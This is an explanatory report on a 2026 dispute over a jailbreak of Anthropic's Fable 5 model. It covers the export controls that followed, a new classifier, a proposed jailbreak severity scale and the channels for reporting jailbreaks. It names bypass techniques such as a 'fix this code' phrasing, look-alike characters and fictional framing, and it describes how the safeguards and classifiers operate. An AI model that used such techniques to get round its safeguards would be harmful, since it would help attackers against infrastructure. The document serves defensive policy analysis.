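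Willison (2026) also quotes Axios' source as saying that if Anthropic couldn't make its models impossible to jailbreak, the matter might come down to an "attitude fix". Such a fix would be harder to check than a classifier, because a lab has no way to test whether officials feel respected.

### Whether using a model is an export

Lawyers doubted that the Commerce Department could use export law in this way. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the authority "facially plausible" but thought it depended on what Commerce was trying to control. He wrote before Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter and considered several possibilities.

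| What Commerce might control | Whom that would affect | Legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights, the numbers that make it up | Foreign staff at Anthropic who handle them | Weights fit the law best, but they never leave Anthropic's servers, so ordinary users don't receive them |
| Dangerous answers, such as attack code | Foreign users who obtain them | A ban on all use would need proof that Anthropic's filters don't work |
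| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | Export controls haven't traditionally covered the remote use of software |

The letter turned out to cover the models themselves and did not mention particular answers. Harvard Law Review found this hard to reconcile with Commerce's own rules, under which a company makes a deemed export only when it "releases" technology or source code to a foreign person. Commerce's export bureau explained in 2016 that potential access isn't a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. Fable's users send questions and get answers without ever seeing its weights or code.

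Commerce could reply that users can copy a model through its answers. In distillation, someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has often accused Chinese labs of doing this. But the same rules exempt object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. Harvard Law Review's essay argues that if object code doesn't count as a release despite this, an answer shouldn't count as one just because distillation is possible.

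The provisions that Lutnick cited raised further doubts. One covers military-intelligence uses in specified countries, including Russia and China, but his letter restricted foreign nationals from every country and named no such use. Another allows interim controls on emerging technology. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" and might conflict with the First Amendment, because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that members thought existing law didn't cover it.

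Four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick 12 questions on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026). They asked which technical evaluations he had relied on, whether other models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem, and what would persuade him to lift the controls. They wanted answers by 26 June, but it isn't clear whether Commerce replied. On 23 June the company Legion Legaltech sued, arguing that access through the cloud isn't a release.

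Lutnick's next letter to Anthropic, dated 26 June, still used the term "deemed exports", so the department evidently hadn't abandoned its reading of the law. Commerce lifted the remaining controls four days later without publicly defending that reading, and it could rely on the same reading again.

### Mythos returns first

Senior technical staff from Anthropic, including Carlini, went to Washington after the shutdown. Tom Brown, a co-founder, had long calls that weekend with Lutnick and Cairncross, according to The Executive Brief's *White House and Anthropic pivot from export controls to AI security benchmarks*, which summarises Politico's reporting. Herrera and Nolan write that the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday 16 June, but two days later Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal that would restore the models and include a joint framework for judging when a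 jailbreak was dangerous. Some officials also wanted Anthropic to acknowledge that it could have handled the release and its communication with the White House better, but the company's 30 June announcement does not do so.

On Friday 26 June Lutnick wrote to Brown that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. He cited "significant progress" in the talks, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the approved group consisted of more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give these organisations, their foreign employees or its own foreign staff access to the model. Controls remained for everyone else, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights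 limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and Fable stayed offline.

The model with fewer safeguards came back first, which fits the earlier signs that officials cared more about who was using the underlying model than about a jailbreak of Fable. In his letter, Lutnick said Commerce had evaluated "diversion risks", the export-control term for the danger that a product ends up with someone who shouldn't have it.

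### The new classifier and CAISI's tests

For Fable, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases, and that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* gives the figure as 99.9%, which Anthropic doesn't claim in its announcement. No outside body has publicly confirmed either figure. Anthropic doesn't say how many prompts it tried or how much they differed from Amazon's wording, so readers can't judge from the figure how well the classifier would handle a new phrasing.

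Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* notes that the classifier does not change the model's abilities. When it blocks a request, it notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's own tests found that Opus 4.8 can find the same vulnerabilities that Amazon reported Fable finding, so someone repeating Amazon's tests might still get much the same answers. The change would matter more on harder targets, where an attacker whose request was blocked would get help only from a weaker model.

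Anthropic admits that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but does not say how often. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic's figure, if accurate, is evidence against the first prediction, at least for this technique, but the additional false alarms support the second.

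Anthropic also reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly even of the safeguards in place when Lutnick imposed the controls. Days after the June order, administration officials had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. Customers therefore had no public source for CAISI's verdict except Anthropic, which had the most to gain from a favourable one.

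### The terms of 30 June

Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on Tuesday 30 June, 18 days after he had imposed them. Fable returned worldwide the next day, while Mythos 5 remained limited to approved US organisations. In his letter, as Reuters reported it in Mint's *‘We'll begin restoring access tomorrow’*, Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed:

- to detect and address security risks in the models proactively
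- to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for Mythos, Fable and future models
- to inform the government of any malicious activity

Commerce can reimpose the restrictions if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks these commitments, according to DW. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. The June order had set up a voluntary scheme that was not supposed to require a licence, but Fable needed the government's approval to return. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at Commerce under George W. Bush, welcomed the lifting of the controls but wrote on LinkedIn that the episode showed the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

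Anthropic published a longer list of its own commitments. For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it will give government testers expanded early access to the model and its safeguards, and assign staff to work with them. It also promised computing power for government research. Some of this continues nearly two years of work with CAISI. Anthropic asked that the eventual rules become law and apply equally to every lab.

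One of Anthropic's commitments is to investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, notify the government of them and share the new safeguards for independent testing. A tester who reports a serious finding only to Anthropic could therefore expect officials to hear of it. But Anthropic would decide whether a finding was significant, and it had disagreed with officials about that on 12 June.

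## July 2026: a proposed scale for the severity of jailbreaks

When Anthropic promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks, neither side had a definition of "significant". On 12 June Dario Amodei had called Amazon's finding minor, and officials had called it a threat to national security. In the first days of July Anthropic published an early draft of Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), a scale from CJS-0 to CJS-4 meant to narrow such disagreements.

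### Why labs and officials wanted a scale

People disagreed about other jailbreaks of Fable 5 too. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got past its safeguards with tricks including look-alike characters and fictional stories. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) said that Fable's restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days". On 30 June, Anthropic classed every jailbreak of Fable reported by then as minor, meaning that none had reached the core harmful behaviours its safeguards are meant to block.

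Labs need a severity measure to decide which reports to deal with first, and officials need one to decide when to step in. Two officials said in June that the framework they were working on with Anthropic would help guide government intervention, according to Politico's *White House Works With Anthropic on AI Model Security Rules* (2026).

Neither group can wait for a model that nobody can jailbreak. According to Resilient Cyber, Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, published a proof in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can stop every hostile prompt. A severity scale tries to estimate how much harm a successful prompt would allow, which the proof doesn't cover.

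### The four axes

Anthropic scores a jailbreak on four axes. Two of them, capability gain and breadth, describe what the jailbreak gives an attacker. The other two, ease of weaponisation and discoverability, describe how soon it could become a real-world problem.

| Axis | What it measures | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including other AI models | 0: no further than existing tools | 4: expert-level output, or much faster work for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
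| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | 0: a single vulnerability | Many different kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt, or success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | 0: months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter who keeps it secret | Full score: already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

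*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) lists an intermediate level of discoverability for techniques that testers can find with standard effort.

Capability gain concerns knowledge of hacking, while ease of weaponisation concerns skill in prompting AI models. A jailbreak would score high on gain and low on ease if it took an expert prompter a week to operate but produced attacks that professional hackers couldn't have written. Unreliable output lowers the gain. If only three of the 50 flaws a model lists are real, the attacker needs the expertise that the model was supposed to replace to pick them out.

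In El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), the Spanish security researcher Chema Alonso explains ease of weaponisation in terms of whether someone could build the jailbreak into an application that works consistently. If so, people with no prompting skill could use it too.

### From four scores to one level

Anthropic adds the four scores and converts the total into a level: None or Informational (CJS-0), Low (CJS-1), Medium (CJS-2), High (CJS-3) or Critical (CJS-4). Each level is supposed to be several times as serious as the one below.

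Adding the scores makes sense if each point multiplies the danger. Suppose, just to keep the arithmetic easy, that each point doubles it. A jailbreak with scores of 2, 1, 3 and 1 then multiplies the danger by 4, 2, 8 and 2, which comes to 128. Adding the scores gives 7, and doubling seven times also gives 128.

A jailbreak with zero capability gain could still total 5 points, with scores of 0, 1, 3 and 1, although an attacker could do just as much without it. Under the draft, scoring therefore stops when capability gain is zero, and the finding is rated CJS-0. One of Anthropic's examples, as Mitchell describes it, is an SQL injection, an old attack that slips database commands into a website's input fields. Common tutorials teach it, so it would score high on discoverability, but it rates CJS-0. At the other extreme, a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across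 many offensive tasks rates CJS-4.

The total sets a minimum level. Graders may go higher if they think the rubric underestimates the danger, but they may not go lower. Anthropic suggests three reasons for raising a level:

- One output is dangerous enough by itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software.
- The lab can't block the jailbreak soon, because it exploits a fundamental ability of the model.
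- The jailbreak becomes much more dangerous in combination with others that are still open.

Anthropic doesn't explain why judgement may raise the level but not lower it. One advantage is that a lab, which has a commercial reason to grade low, can't use judgement to reduce the level after adding up the scores. But it can still give a low score for capability gain.

### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

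Anthropic's example of the effect of time is Log4Shell, a flaw in the logging software Log4j that became public in December 2021. An attacker could exploit it over a network without logging in. Oracle lists it with the maximum CVSS base score, 10.0.

Anthropic imagines three cases in which someone jailbreaks a model into finding the Log4Shell flaw. Two are set in 2021, when no other tool or model can find it. The jailbreak gives the attacker something they couldn't get elsewhere, so it counts as more severe. The third is set in 2026, when every scanner detects the flaw. The capability gain is then zero and scoring stops at CJS-0, even though the model does the same thing in all three cases.

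The 2021 examples also help explain why graders may raise a level. A technique that finds only Log4Shell scores 0 for breadth, which limits its total score. But in 2021 it would have revealed a new critical flaw in widely used software, which is the first of Anthropic's reasons for raising a level.

A CJS level only makes sense with a date, because it describes what an attacker gains at a particular time, whereas Log4Shell's CVSS base score describes the flaw itself and doesn't fall as scanners improve. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (according to Kumari), had already described this problem in February. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) warns that a capability considered advanced today may later become commonplace in defensive work. A CJS level can also rise over time, because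 a secret technique gains points for discoverability once someone publishes it.

### Amazon's finding, scored twice

The scores below are the author's illustration and have no official standing. They rely on Anthropic's and Moussouris's accounts of Amazon's report.

| Axis | If Anthropic's replication is right | If the technique gives attackers a small gain |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0, because weaker models produced the same outputs | 1 |
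| Breadth | Not scored | Probably high, because "fix this code" fits almost any program |
| Ease of weaponisation | Not scored | Middling, because the prompt is simple but the scripts took several manual steps |
| Discoverability | Not scored | Full, because the wording is now public |
| Level | CJS-0 | Above CJS-0, perhaps well above |

The second column assumes that on a harder target the technique would bring out some of the ability that Fable shares with Mythos 5. The technique then gets a single point for capability gain, which means that all the points from the other three axes also count. A grader could then raise the level again by arguing that the lab can't block the jailbreak soon. Moussouris's prediction that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour supports that argument, while Anthropic's new classifier, if it works as claimed, weakens it.

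Capability gain therefore decides the outcome, and the evidence for scoring it is incomplete without a trial on harder targets. If both sides had used the scale on 12 June, they would probably still have disagreed, but about a question that CAISI could test. CAISI would still have lacked the time to test it, because officials gave Anthropic only 90 minutes.

Alongside the scale, Anthropic published a list of what Fable's classifiers should block. Fixing simple or already identified flaws counts as benign, and finding flaws that other models can also find counts as low-risk. Exploit development counts as high-risk, whether or not other models can do it, and probably includes the code Fable wrote to demonstrate an exploit. A safeguard meant to block such code can fail without giving attackers anything new, so CJS-0 is a defensible grade. But the code's probable high-risk status is in tension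 with Anthropic's statement on 30 June that the technique gave access only to "routine defensive cybersecurity work".

### Who measures the baseline

Anthropic wrote the draft with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Resilient Cyber argues that a scale owned by the companies it grades will have a credibility problem. It compares this to software vendors keeping their own scoring systems, which some do. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* says Anthropic is trying to write rules that the entire industry might have to follow. Techzine admits its knowledge is limited, but it still agrees with Anthropic that Amazon's jailbreak was minor at most.

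In Anthropic's defence, it released the draft early and invited criticism from academia, industry, civil society and government. The partners also include Amazon, whose report started the dispute, and other competitors that have no reason to favour Anthropic's models. But Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell AI models or access to them, so a lenient scale could suit all three.

Who scores capability gain probably matters more than who wrote the scale. Scoring it requires giving the same task to weaker models and seeing how far they get. Whoever runs the comparison chooses the models, the prompts, the number of attempts and the hints. With enough hints, a weak model may find a flaw that it would miss with one attempt and no help, which lowers the jailbreak's score. A lab could choose the conditions to make a jailbreak look trivial, and an official who already wanted restrictions could choose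 them to make the same jailbreak look alarming.

The best remedy is for someone else to repeat the comparison. Many of the comparison models are publicly available, so CAISI, UK AISI or a university could do this if they had the prompts and outputs. Amazon's report was unpublished, so only people who already had it, or were shown it by Amazon, Anthropic or the government, could check the result.

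Public benchmarks can give some independent evidence. Alonso cites ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which test how well AI systems exploit software flaws, and says Mythos did much better on them than other models. The results suggest that Fable's safeguards protect abilities other models lack, but they don't measure how much of that ability a given jailbreak releases.

The baseline is harder to define when one jailbreak works on several labs' models. Each lab could point to the others' models as proof that attackers gain nothing new. To prevent that, graders would have to exclude any model that gives the same help only because of the same jailbreak.

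### How secrecy changes the score

A tester's choice of whom to tell can change a jailbreak's severity level. Suppose she finds one that scores 3 for capability gain, 2 for breadth and 2 for ease of weaponisation, and she reports it privately to the lab. Because she is a trusted reporter and keeps the technique confidential, it scores 0 for discoverability, and the total is 7. If she posts the same jailbreak on X, it gets the full score for discoverability, which may move it up a level.

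The difference is reasonable, because a technique that only two parties know is less dangerous at first than one anybody can copy. But scoring it 0 assumes that nobody else will find it, and CISA's July guide warns software makers not to count on that.

The rubric also gives two conflicting scores to a technique that is both secret and easy to find. On the morning of 11 June, as far as anyone has reported, few people outside Amazon knew that "fix this code" got past Fable's safeguards, which points to a score of 0. But the phrase is so simple that it "might as well be public", in Anthropic's words, which earns the full score. Graders could avoid the conflict by scoring only how hard a technique is to find and recording separately who knows about it.

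Someone also has to decide which reporters count as trusted. A tester who sends the same private message to the lab and to CISA gives attackers almost no extra help, so her finding should keep its low discoverability score, but the draft doesn't make this explicit. A lab that saw her report to CISA as a breach of confidence could raise that score, though it would have little reason to want a higher severity rating for a jailbreak of its own model. A more realistic risk is that a tester will publish an unanswered report, partly because publication raises the severity level and puts more pressure on the lab.

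### What the scale leaves out

CJS covers only cyberattacks, and Anthropic still grades biological jailbreaks by its own internal rubric. Starting with cyberattacks is justified because they are easier to test. A tester can run an exploit on her own equipment and see if it works. To find out whether a model's instructions for making a pathogen work, she would have to do dangerous experiments that very few people can do legally. But labs and officials still have no shared measure for jailbreaks involving biological or chemical weapons.

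The four axes also leave out where the model is used. Resilient Cyber points out that a jailbreak of a customer-service chatbot is very different from the same jailbreak of a model that controls a company's production systems. CVSS has the same weakness. Critics had complained that CVSS base scores ignored whether attackers were using a flaw and whether the affected system was exposed. CISA has replaced federal patching rules based on CVSS with a decision method called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization. A lab can't know how every customer has set up its model, so customers would have to add this information themselves. Resilient Cyber expects that most won't, because most didn't with CVSS.

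Attackers' use of a jailbreak isn't one of the axes either, but it appears in Anthropic's response plan. On 30 June Anthropic promised to start deploying preliminary mitigations for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it had confirmed their severity. Its example was a jailbreak that attackers were using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks. It also said it was setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. The announcement didn't describe the response to less severe jailbreaks or suggest a level at which a government should intervene, although officials had wanted the framework partly for that purpose.

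### Rival scales and the November framework

0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly* presents another scale, JEF, which comes from a bounty programme for AI flaws. One of JEF's three factors, "blast radius", counts how many models and vendors a jailbreak affects. The breadth axis in CJS counts tasks and targets, so a jailbreak gets no extra points for working on five labs' models. JEF would be more useful to someone deciding how many labs to warn.

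OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software risks, is developing a broader scale called AIVSS, which also covers problems such as poisoned training data. It was at version 0.8 when Resilient Cyber discussed Anthropic's proposal. Its founding members include people from NIST, the NSA, CISA, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. Resilient Cyber's author, also a founding member, would like the work on jailbreaks to move to OWASP or a similar body. Their main worry is that each lab and regulator will end up with its own scale, which was roughly the situation in software before CVSS.

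In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework, which it intends as a standard across labs. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes four components that closely match Anthropic's: capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. Each is scored from 0 to 3. The first two measure severity and the last two measure likelihood, and together they produce a rating from low to critical.

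The forum made capability gain even more important than CJS does. According to Tom's Hardware, the score for capability gain sets both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores. If so, a technique with a slight gain couldn't earn a high rating just because it was broad, easy and well known. That would largely remove the jump in the second scoring of Amazon's finding, where one point for capability gain allowed all the other scores to count.

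A score of 3 for capability gain means the jailbroken model can carry out cyberattacks about as well as a model with no safeguards. For Fable, a grader could therefore compare the jailbroken model with Mythos 5, which would come close to answering the question that Anthropic's replication left open. Amazon had access to both models in June.

A score of 0 means the jailbreak offers nothing beyond existing models and tools. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a jailbroken model that floods a website with traffic until the site goes down. Attackers can already buy that service on the black market, so the jailbreak helps them only if it produces a better attack than they could buy. The forum stresses that a jailbreak scored 0 can still be harmful, and that labs should still deal with it through their usual policies and standard security ratings.

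The framework brings in labs that CJS's drafters didn't name, including OpenAI, but it has the same two main weaknesses as CJS. Labs wrote it, and it covers only cyber safeguards. Like CJS's, its baseline also moves as models improve. The forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then. No government is known to have adopted either scale.

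## July and August 2026: new reporting routes and plans for a clearinghouse

In July 2026 Anthropic opened a programme for outside testers to report cyber jailbreaks. Testers could also now use FLARE-AI, a form that can send one report to several organisations. Anthropic had just promised to tell the US government about significant jailbreaks, so a report to the lab could now reach the government too. In August Barton-Cooper and Gleave proposed an independent body that would tell labs and governments about jailbreaks at the same time.

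### Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks

Anthropic announced the programme on 30 June, the day the Commerce Department lifted the export controls. It runs on HackerOne and takes potential cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. As Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe them, its terms are much looser than those of the biology bounty:

- Anyone can submit a jailbreak, and nobody has to sign an NDA.
- Anthropic doesn't pay for findings.
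- Testers may publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic.
- Testers may report the same jailbreak to other affected labs.

This is close to how software companies practise coordinated disclosure. A tester who finds that the same phrasing jailbreaks both Fable 5 and a rival's model can report it to both labs the same day.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave's summary of the terms, written in early August, mentions other labs but not governments. A tester who hasn't signed an NDA can probably report privately to CISA or CAISI, because the timing condition applies to publication. But a lab might argue that the freedom to tell other labs implies a limit on telling anyone else. If the rules are no clearer than the summary, Anthropic could settle the point by adding one sentence.

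Testers can also see what counts as a jailbreak. Anthropic's list of what Fable's classifiers should block includes ransomware and the sabotage of power, water and transport systems. So a researcher who gets Fable to write code for attacking a power plant knows her finding is in scope, which she couldn't be sure of at CISA. Getting the model to reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions a lab gives it, is out of scope, and Anthropic publishes those instructions itself.

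The programme covers one model and one type of harm, and the lack of payment is odd. As Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out, Anthropic itself has written that a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market if there are no legitimate, well-paid channels. Yet it pays for universal jailbreaks in biology and offers nothing for one that could help someone attack a bank. Paying for every narrow cyber jailbreak would be expensive and might attract many trivial reports, but Anthropic could avoid most of both problems by paying only for findings at the upper levels of its severity scale.

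Testers may also worry about losing their accounts. In its paid bounty for ordinary security flaws, Anthropic tells testers to register with a HackerOne email address and identify themselves by their HackerOne name, which helps staff investigate and confirm their reports. Anthropic's two posts introducing the cyber programme describe no such arrangement. Without one, Anthropic could close a tester's account before she finds anything to report.

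Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic opened a channel for cyber jailbreaks but kept the one for biology closed because of outside pressure rather than a difference in risk. The date of the announcement supports their view, although a leaked biological jailbreak could do more damage than a leaked cyber one.

### When the lab tells the government

On 30 June Anthropic promised to investigate and triage significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and then notify "appropriate government counterparts". It will also share its new safeguards for testing, watch its main reporting channels around the clock, show officials its threat-intelligence reports before publishing them, and take part in the federal clearinghouse for software flaws.

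If Anthropic keeps to this order, it will hear of a jailbreak before officials do, and they will get its assessment with the news. On 12 June the two sides were still arguing about severity when the controls arrived. But Anthropic set no deadline for notifying anyone and didn't say which officials are "appropriate". In the ten weeks before the announcement, it had dealt with the National Cyber Director's office, the White House science office, the Treasury, Commerce and several national security agencies. Which officials it notifies matters because CAISI can only test a jailbreak, while the Commerce Secretary can restrict the model.

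The announcement doesn't say whether Anthropic will ask a tester before it passes on her report, tell her afterwards or reveal her name. This could matter a good deal to a tester abroad who doesn't want US security agencies to know who she is, even if it doesn't bother a university researcher in Boston. It could also matter a good deal to someone who tried the model's attack code on a machine she didn't own, because the order of 2 June directed prosecutors to prioritise cases of hacking with AI.

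A tester who writes to Anthropic instead of CISA may also lose CISA's exemption from the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, because Anthropic's promise does not extend that exemption to jailbreaks the lab passes on.

Testers in the biology bounty are under an NDA that forbids them to tell a government what they found without Anthropic's consent. Anthropic's promise isn't limited to cyber jailbreaks, so the company may tell the government itself, but officials would then hear only its account. If Anthropic called a finding minor, or didn't think it significant enough to pass on, the tester couldn't correct that without breaking the NDA.

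The promise also helps testers, because few of them know which office to write to and CISA's rules fit jailbreaks badly. A lab that has promised to notify the government will also find it harder to keep a serious report to itself. But outsiders can't check whether Anthropic notifies anyone, because Anthropic decides what is significant. A yearly count of reports received and notifications sent would help, and the company could publish one without revealing any techniques.

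A tester who wants officials to have her findings but not her name could report anonymously, if the lab allows it. Only three of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed accepted anonymous reports, including Anthropic's HackerOne form for security flaws. But a lab can't easily ask an anonymous reporter follow-up questions or agree on a publication date with her.

### How a FLARE-AI report travels

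FLARE-AI lets testers choose who receives their reports. Longpre and colleagues list six required items: an identifier for the reporter, the AI system, the type of flaw, a description, the kinds of harm and the time. Testers can add steps to reproduce the flaw, evidence files, and a session number that lets the lab find the conversation in its logs. The labs had asked for details that most forms don't collect, such as the exact version of the model and whether the tester reached it through the lab's website or another company's product.

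Suppose a tester finds a phrasing that gets two labs' models to write attack code. She answers that the flaw has caused no harm yet but that someone with bad intent could use it, and the form then shows questions about attackers. She names both models, and on the last page the tool has already ticked both labs and suggests a coordinator such as CERT/CC. She can untick any of them and add CISA. The tool then produces a file that each recipient's software can read. By default the tool keeps no copy, so there is no central store of unfixed flaws to steal. The design also lets labs receive the full technical details while public incident databases get only what is fit to publish.

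The version for CISA can include an embargo request, but the tool cannot enforce it. A lab that receives a report has no duty to answer.

Reports for CERT/CC arrive through VINCE, where its experts review them with a related team for AI security incidents. According to Carnegie Mellon University, if they take up a case, they can publish a note about the flaw and give it a CVE number, a public identifier for tracking software flaws. Lauren McIlvenny, who advised on the tool and directs threat analysis at the institute that houses CERT/CC, says that a person who reports a problem in one model usually doesn't check whether other companies' products share it. CERT/CC can check those products for the person who made the report.

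The labs' role is uncertain. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped to develop FLARE-AI, and several of the organisations involved in developing it have committed to connecting their systems to it, Longpre and colleagues write. But helping to design a reporting form takes a lab much less work than answering the reports sent through it. At launch, the tool was a demonstration that for most recipients produced only a file and a list of places to send it, according to Zhu and colleagues.

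Easy reporting could also overwhelm the recipients. Rumman Chowdhury, founder of the AI testing company Humane Intelligence, raises this concern in the WIRED article *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* (Knight, 2026), and thinks such schemes need a credible organisation behind them. Security researchers who tried early versions of FLARE-AI worried about near-duplicates, since anyone can turn one jailbreak into a hundred reports by changing a few words of the prompt. They suggested software that compares the meaning of reports instead of their exact wording.

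Government backing may come from a bill that House members Deborah Ross, Jeff Hurd and Don Beyer introduced in June. It would have NIST write standards for reporting AI flaws and maintain a central database of reported flaws. Members of the FLARE-AI group advised on the bill, although their paper warns that collecting flaws in one place gives attackers a target. NIST would have to decide how much detail to keep about jailbreaks that still work.

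### The clearinghouse proposal

FLARE-AI passes reports on, but it doesn't grade them, set a timetable or pay anyone. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to do all of this. It would work like this:

1. Intake. The clearinghouse accepts reports all year from users and researchers. It checks who they are and has them sign a limited NDA that covers full prompts and harmful answers.
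2. Grading. It grades each jailbreak against a standard rubric that it has built with input from all the leading labs. Outside specialists check the answers that look dangerous.
3. Notice and repair. It notifies all affected labs and the relevant government bodies simultaneously, under an embargo long enough for a reasonable fix. It also helps labs to share their fixes, for instance by hosting examples on which they can train classifiers.
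4. Publication and reward. After the embargo the tester can publish with credit and collects a bounty from a fund that the labs pay into. The clearinghouse publishes how many jailbreaks each model had, how serious they were and how long the fixes took.

The best part of the proposal is the independent grading, because it takes that judgement away from the lab. According to Longpre and colleagues, this was tried on a small scale at the hacker conference DEF CON in 2024, where testers filed reports on an AI model and an independent panel settled disputes about them. But that panel didn't have to worry about a government restricting the model because of its ruling.

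A clearinghouse would be harder to secure than FLARE-AI because it would have to store working jailbreaks for every leading lab's models while it grades them, including some concerning chemical or biological weapons. Checking testers' identities makes it harder for attackers to pose as researchers, but it excludes people who will only report anonymously. The labs would have some influence because they would pay for the bounties, though a common fund would give each lab less than it has over its own programme.

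Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest an interim measure that would cost little and that any lab could adopt immediately. A lab that grades reports of jailbreaks in its own models could let testers appeal to an independent expert. The lab's leaders would have to approve any decision to overrule the expert, and the lab would publish how often it overruled the expert.

### What labs share with each other

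The Frontier Model Forum already has an agreement under which member labs share information about jailbreaks and fixes. In principle, a tester could tell one member and rely on it to warn the others. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the labs to use the agreement heavily and to publish how much they use it. Without those figures, a tester can't count on the agreement when deciding whether to contact a second lab.

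| Route | Who can report | Who hears | Who grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's cyber programme | Anyone | Anthropic, then officials if it considers the jailbreak significant | Anthropic |
| FLARE-AI | Anyone | Whomever the tester selects | Each recipient |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Member labs | Other member labs | Each lab |
| Proposed clearinghouse | Anyone who passes an identity check | Affected labs and governments, simultaneously | The clearinghouse, with outside specialists |

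Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that the forum, Guidelight, SecureBio and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, have made proposals that overlap with theirs. They don't compare the plans or say whether any of these organisations would also tell governments and labs at the same time.

### The June case with simultaneous notice

If the clearinghouse had existed and Amazon had sent it the report on Thursday 11 June, Anthropic and the officials would both have had the same document by that evening. Nobody would have had to argue afterwards about who heard first, and Anthropic could have said for certain that it had seen the right report, instead of writing that it "believed" it had.

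Only the embargo could have given Anthropic extra time, though, not simultaneous notice. If Amazon did notify Anthropic promptly, Anthropic may even have had a slightly longer head start than simultaneous notice would have given it. Anthropic announced its new classifier 18 days after the controls took effect. Negotiations took up some of that time, and Anthropic hasn't said how long the training took. CERT/CC's usual 45 days would have been ample, but one week might have been too short for a proper fix.

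A week might still have been enough for a stopgap. Anthropic says it can adjust the safety margin of its classifiers, so it could have widened the margin over that weekend to cover most requests to fix code. Programmers would have complained, but they could still have used the model for other tasks.

The proposal also lists grading before notification. In June, that order would have left Fable exposed without Anthropic's knowledge while the clearinghouse measured the capability gain, which could take days to do properly. But if the clearinghouse had notified everyone at once and graded afterwards, officials would have had an alarming report and no independent opinion of it, much as they did on 12 June.

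Staggered notification might work better, because the lab, which can repair the model, would hear first. The clearinghouse would tell the lab on the day the report arrived and the government perhaps three days later, with a grade attached. If attackers were already using the technique, it would tell both immediately. The lab couldn't hide the finding during the delay, because the clearinghouse would already have it. Officials might reasonably object to any delay when a report concerns an attack on banks or power grids, and three days may be too short to produce a grade people trust.

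None of this would have helped if Amazon had bypassed the clearinghouse. Jassy could raise his jailbreak report on a White House call that was already scheduled, whereas a student who finds a jailbreak needs someone to pass her report to the government.

### What would hold a government to an embargo

An embargo in software is a promise not to publish. US officials' conduct in June would have complied with one, since they didn't reveal Amazon's technique and Lutnick's letter didn't mention it. But they restricted the product, which an ordinary embargo doesn't forbid. To protect the time for repairs, a clearinghouse would also need governments to promise not to use a report as grounds for restricting a model until the embargo ends. Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't spell out such a promise or explain what would enforce it.

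A company that breaks a disclosure embargo may not get early notice of the next flaw. This is the usual penalty, but it would be a weak threat against a government. The agencies that protect hospitals and power grids would lose their warnings, while the official who ordered the restrictions might hardly notice.

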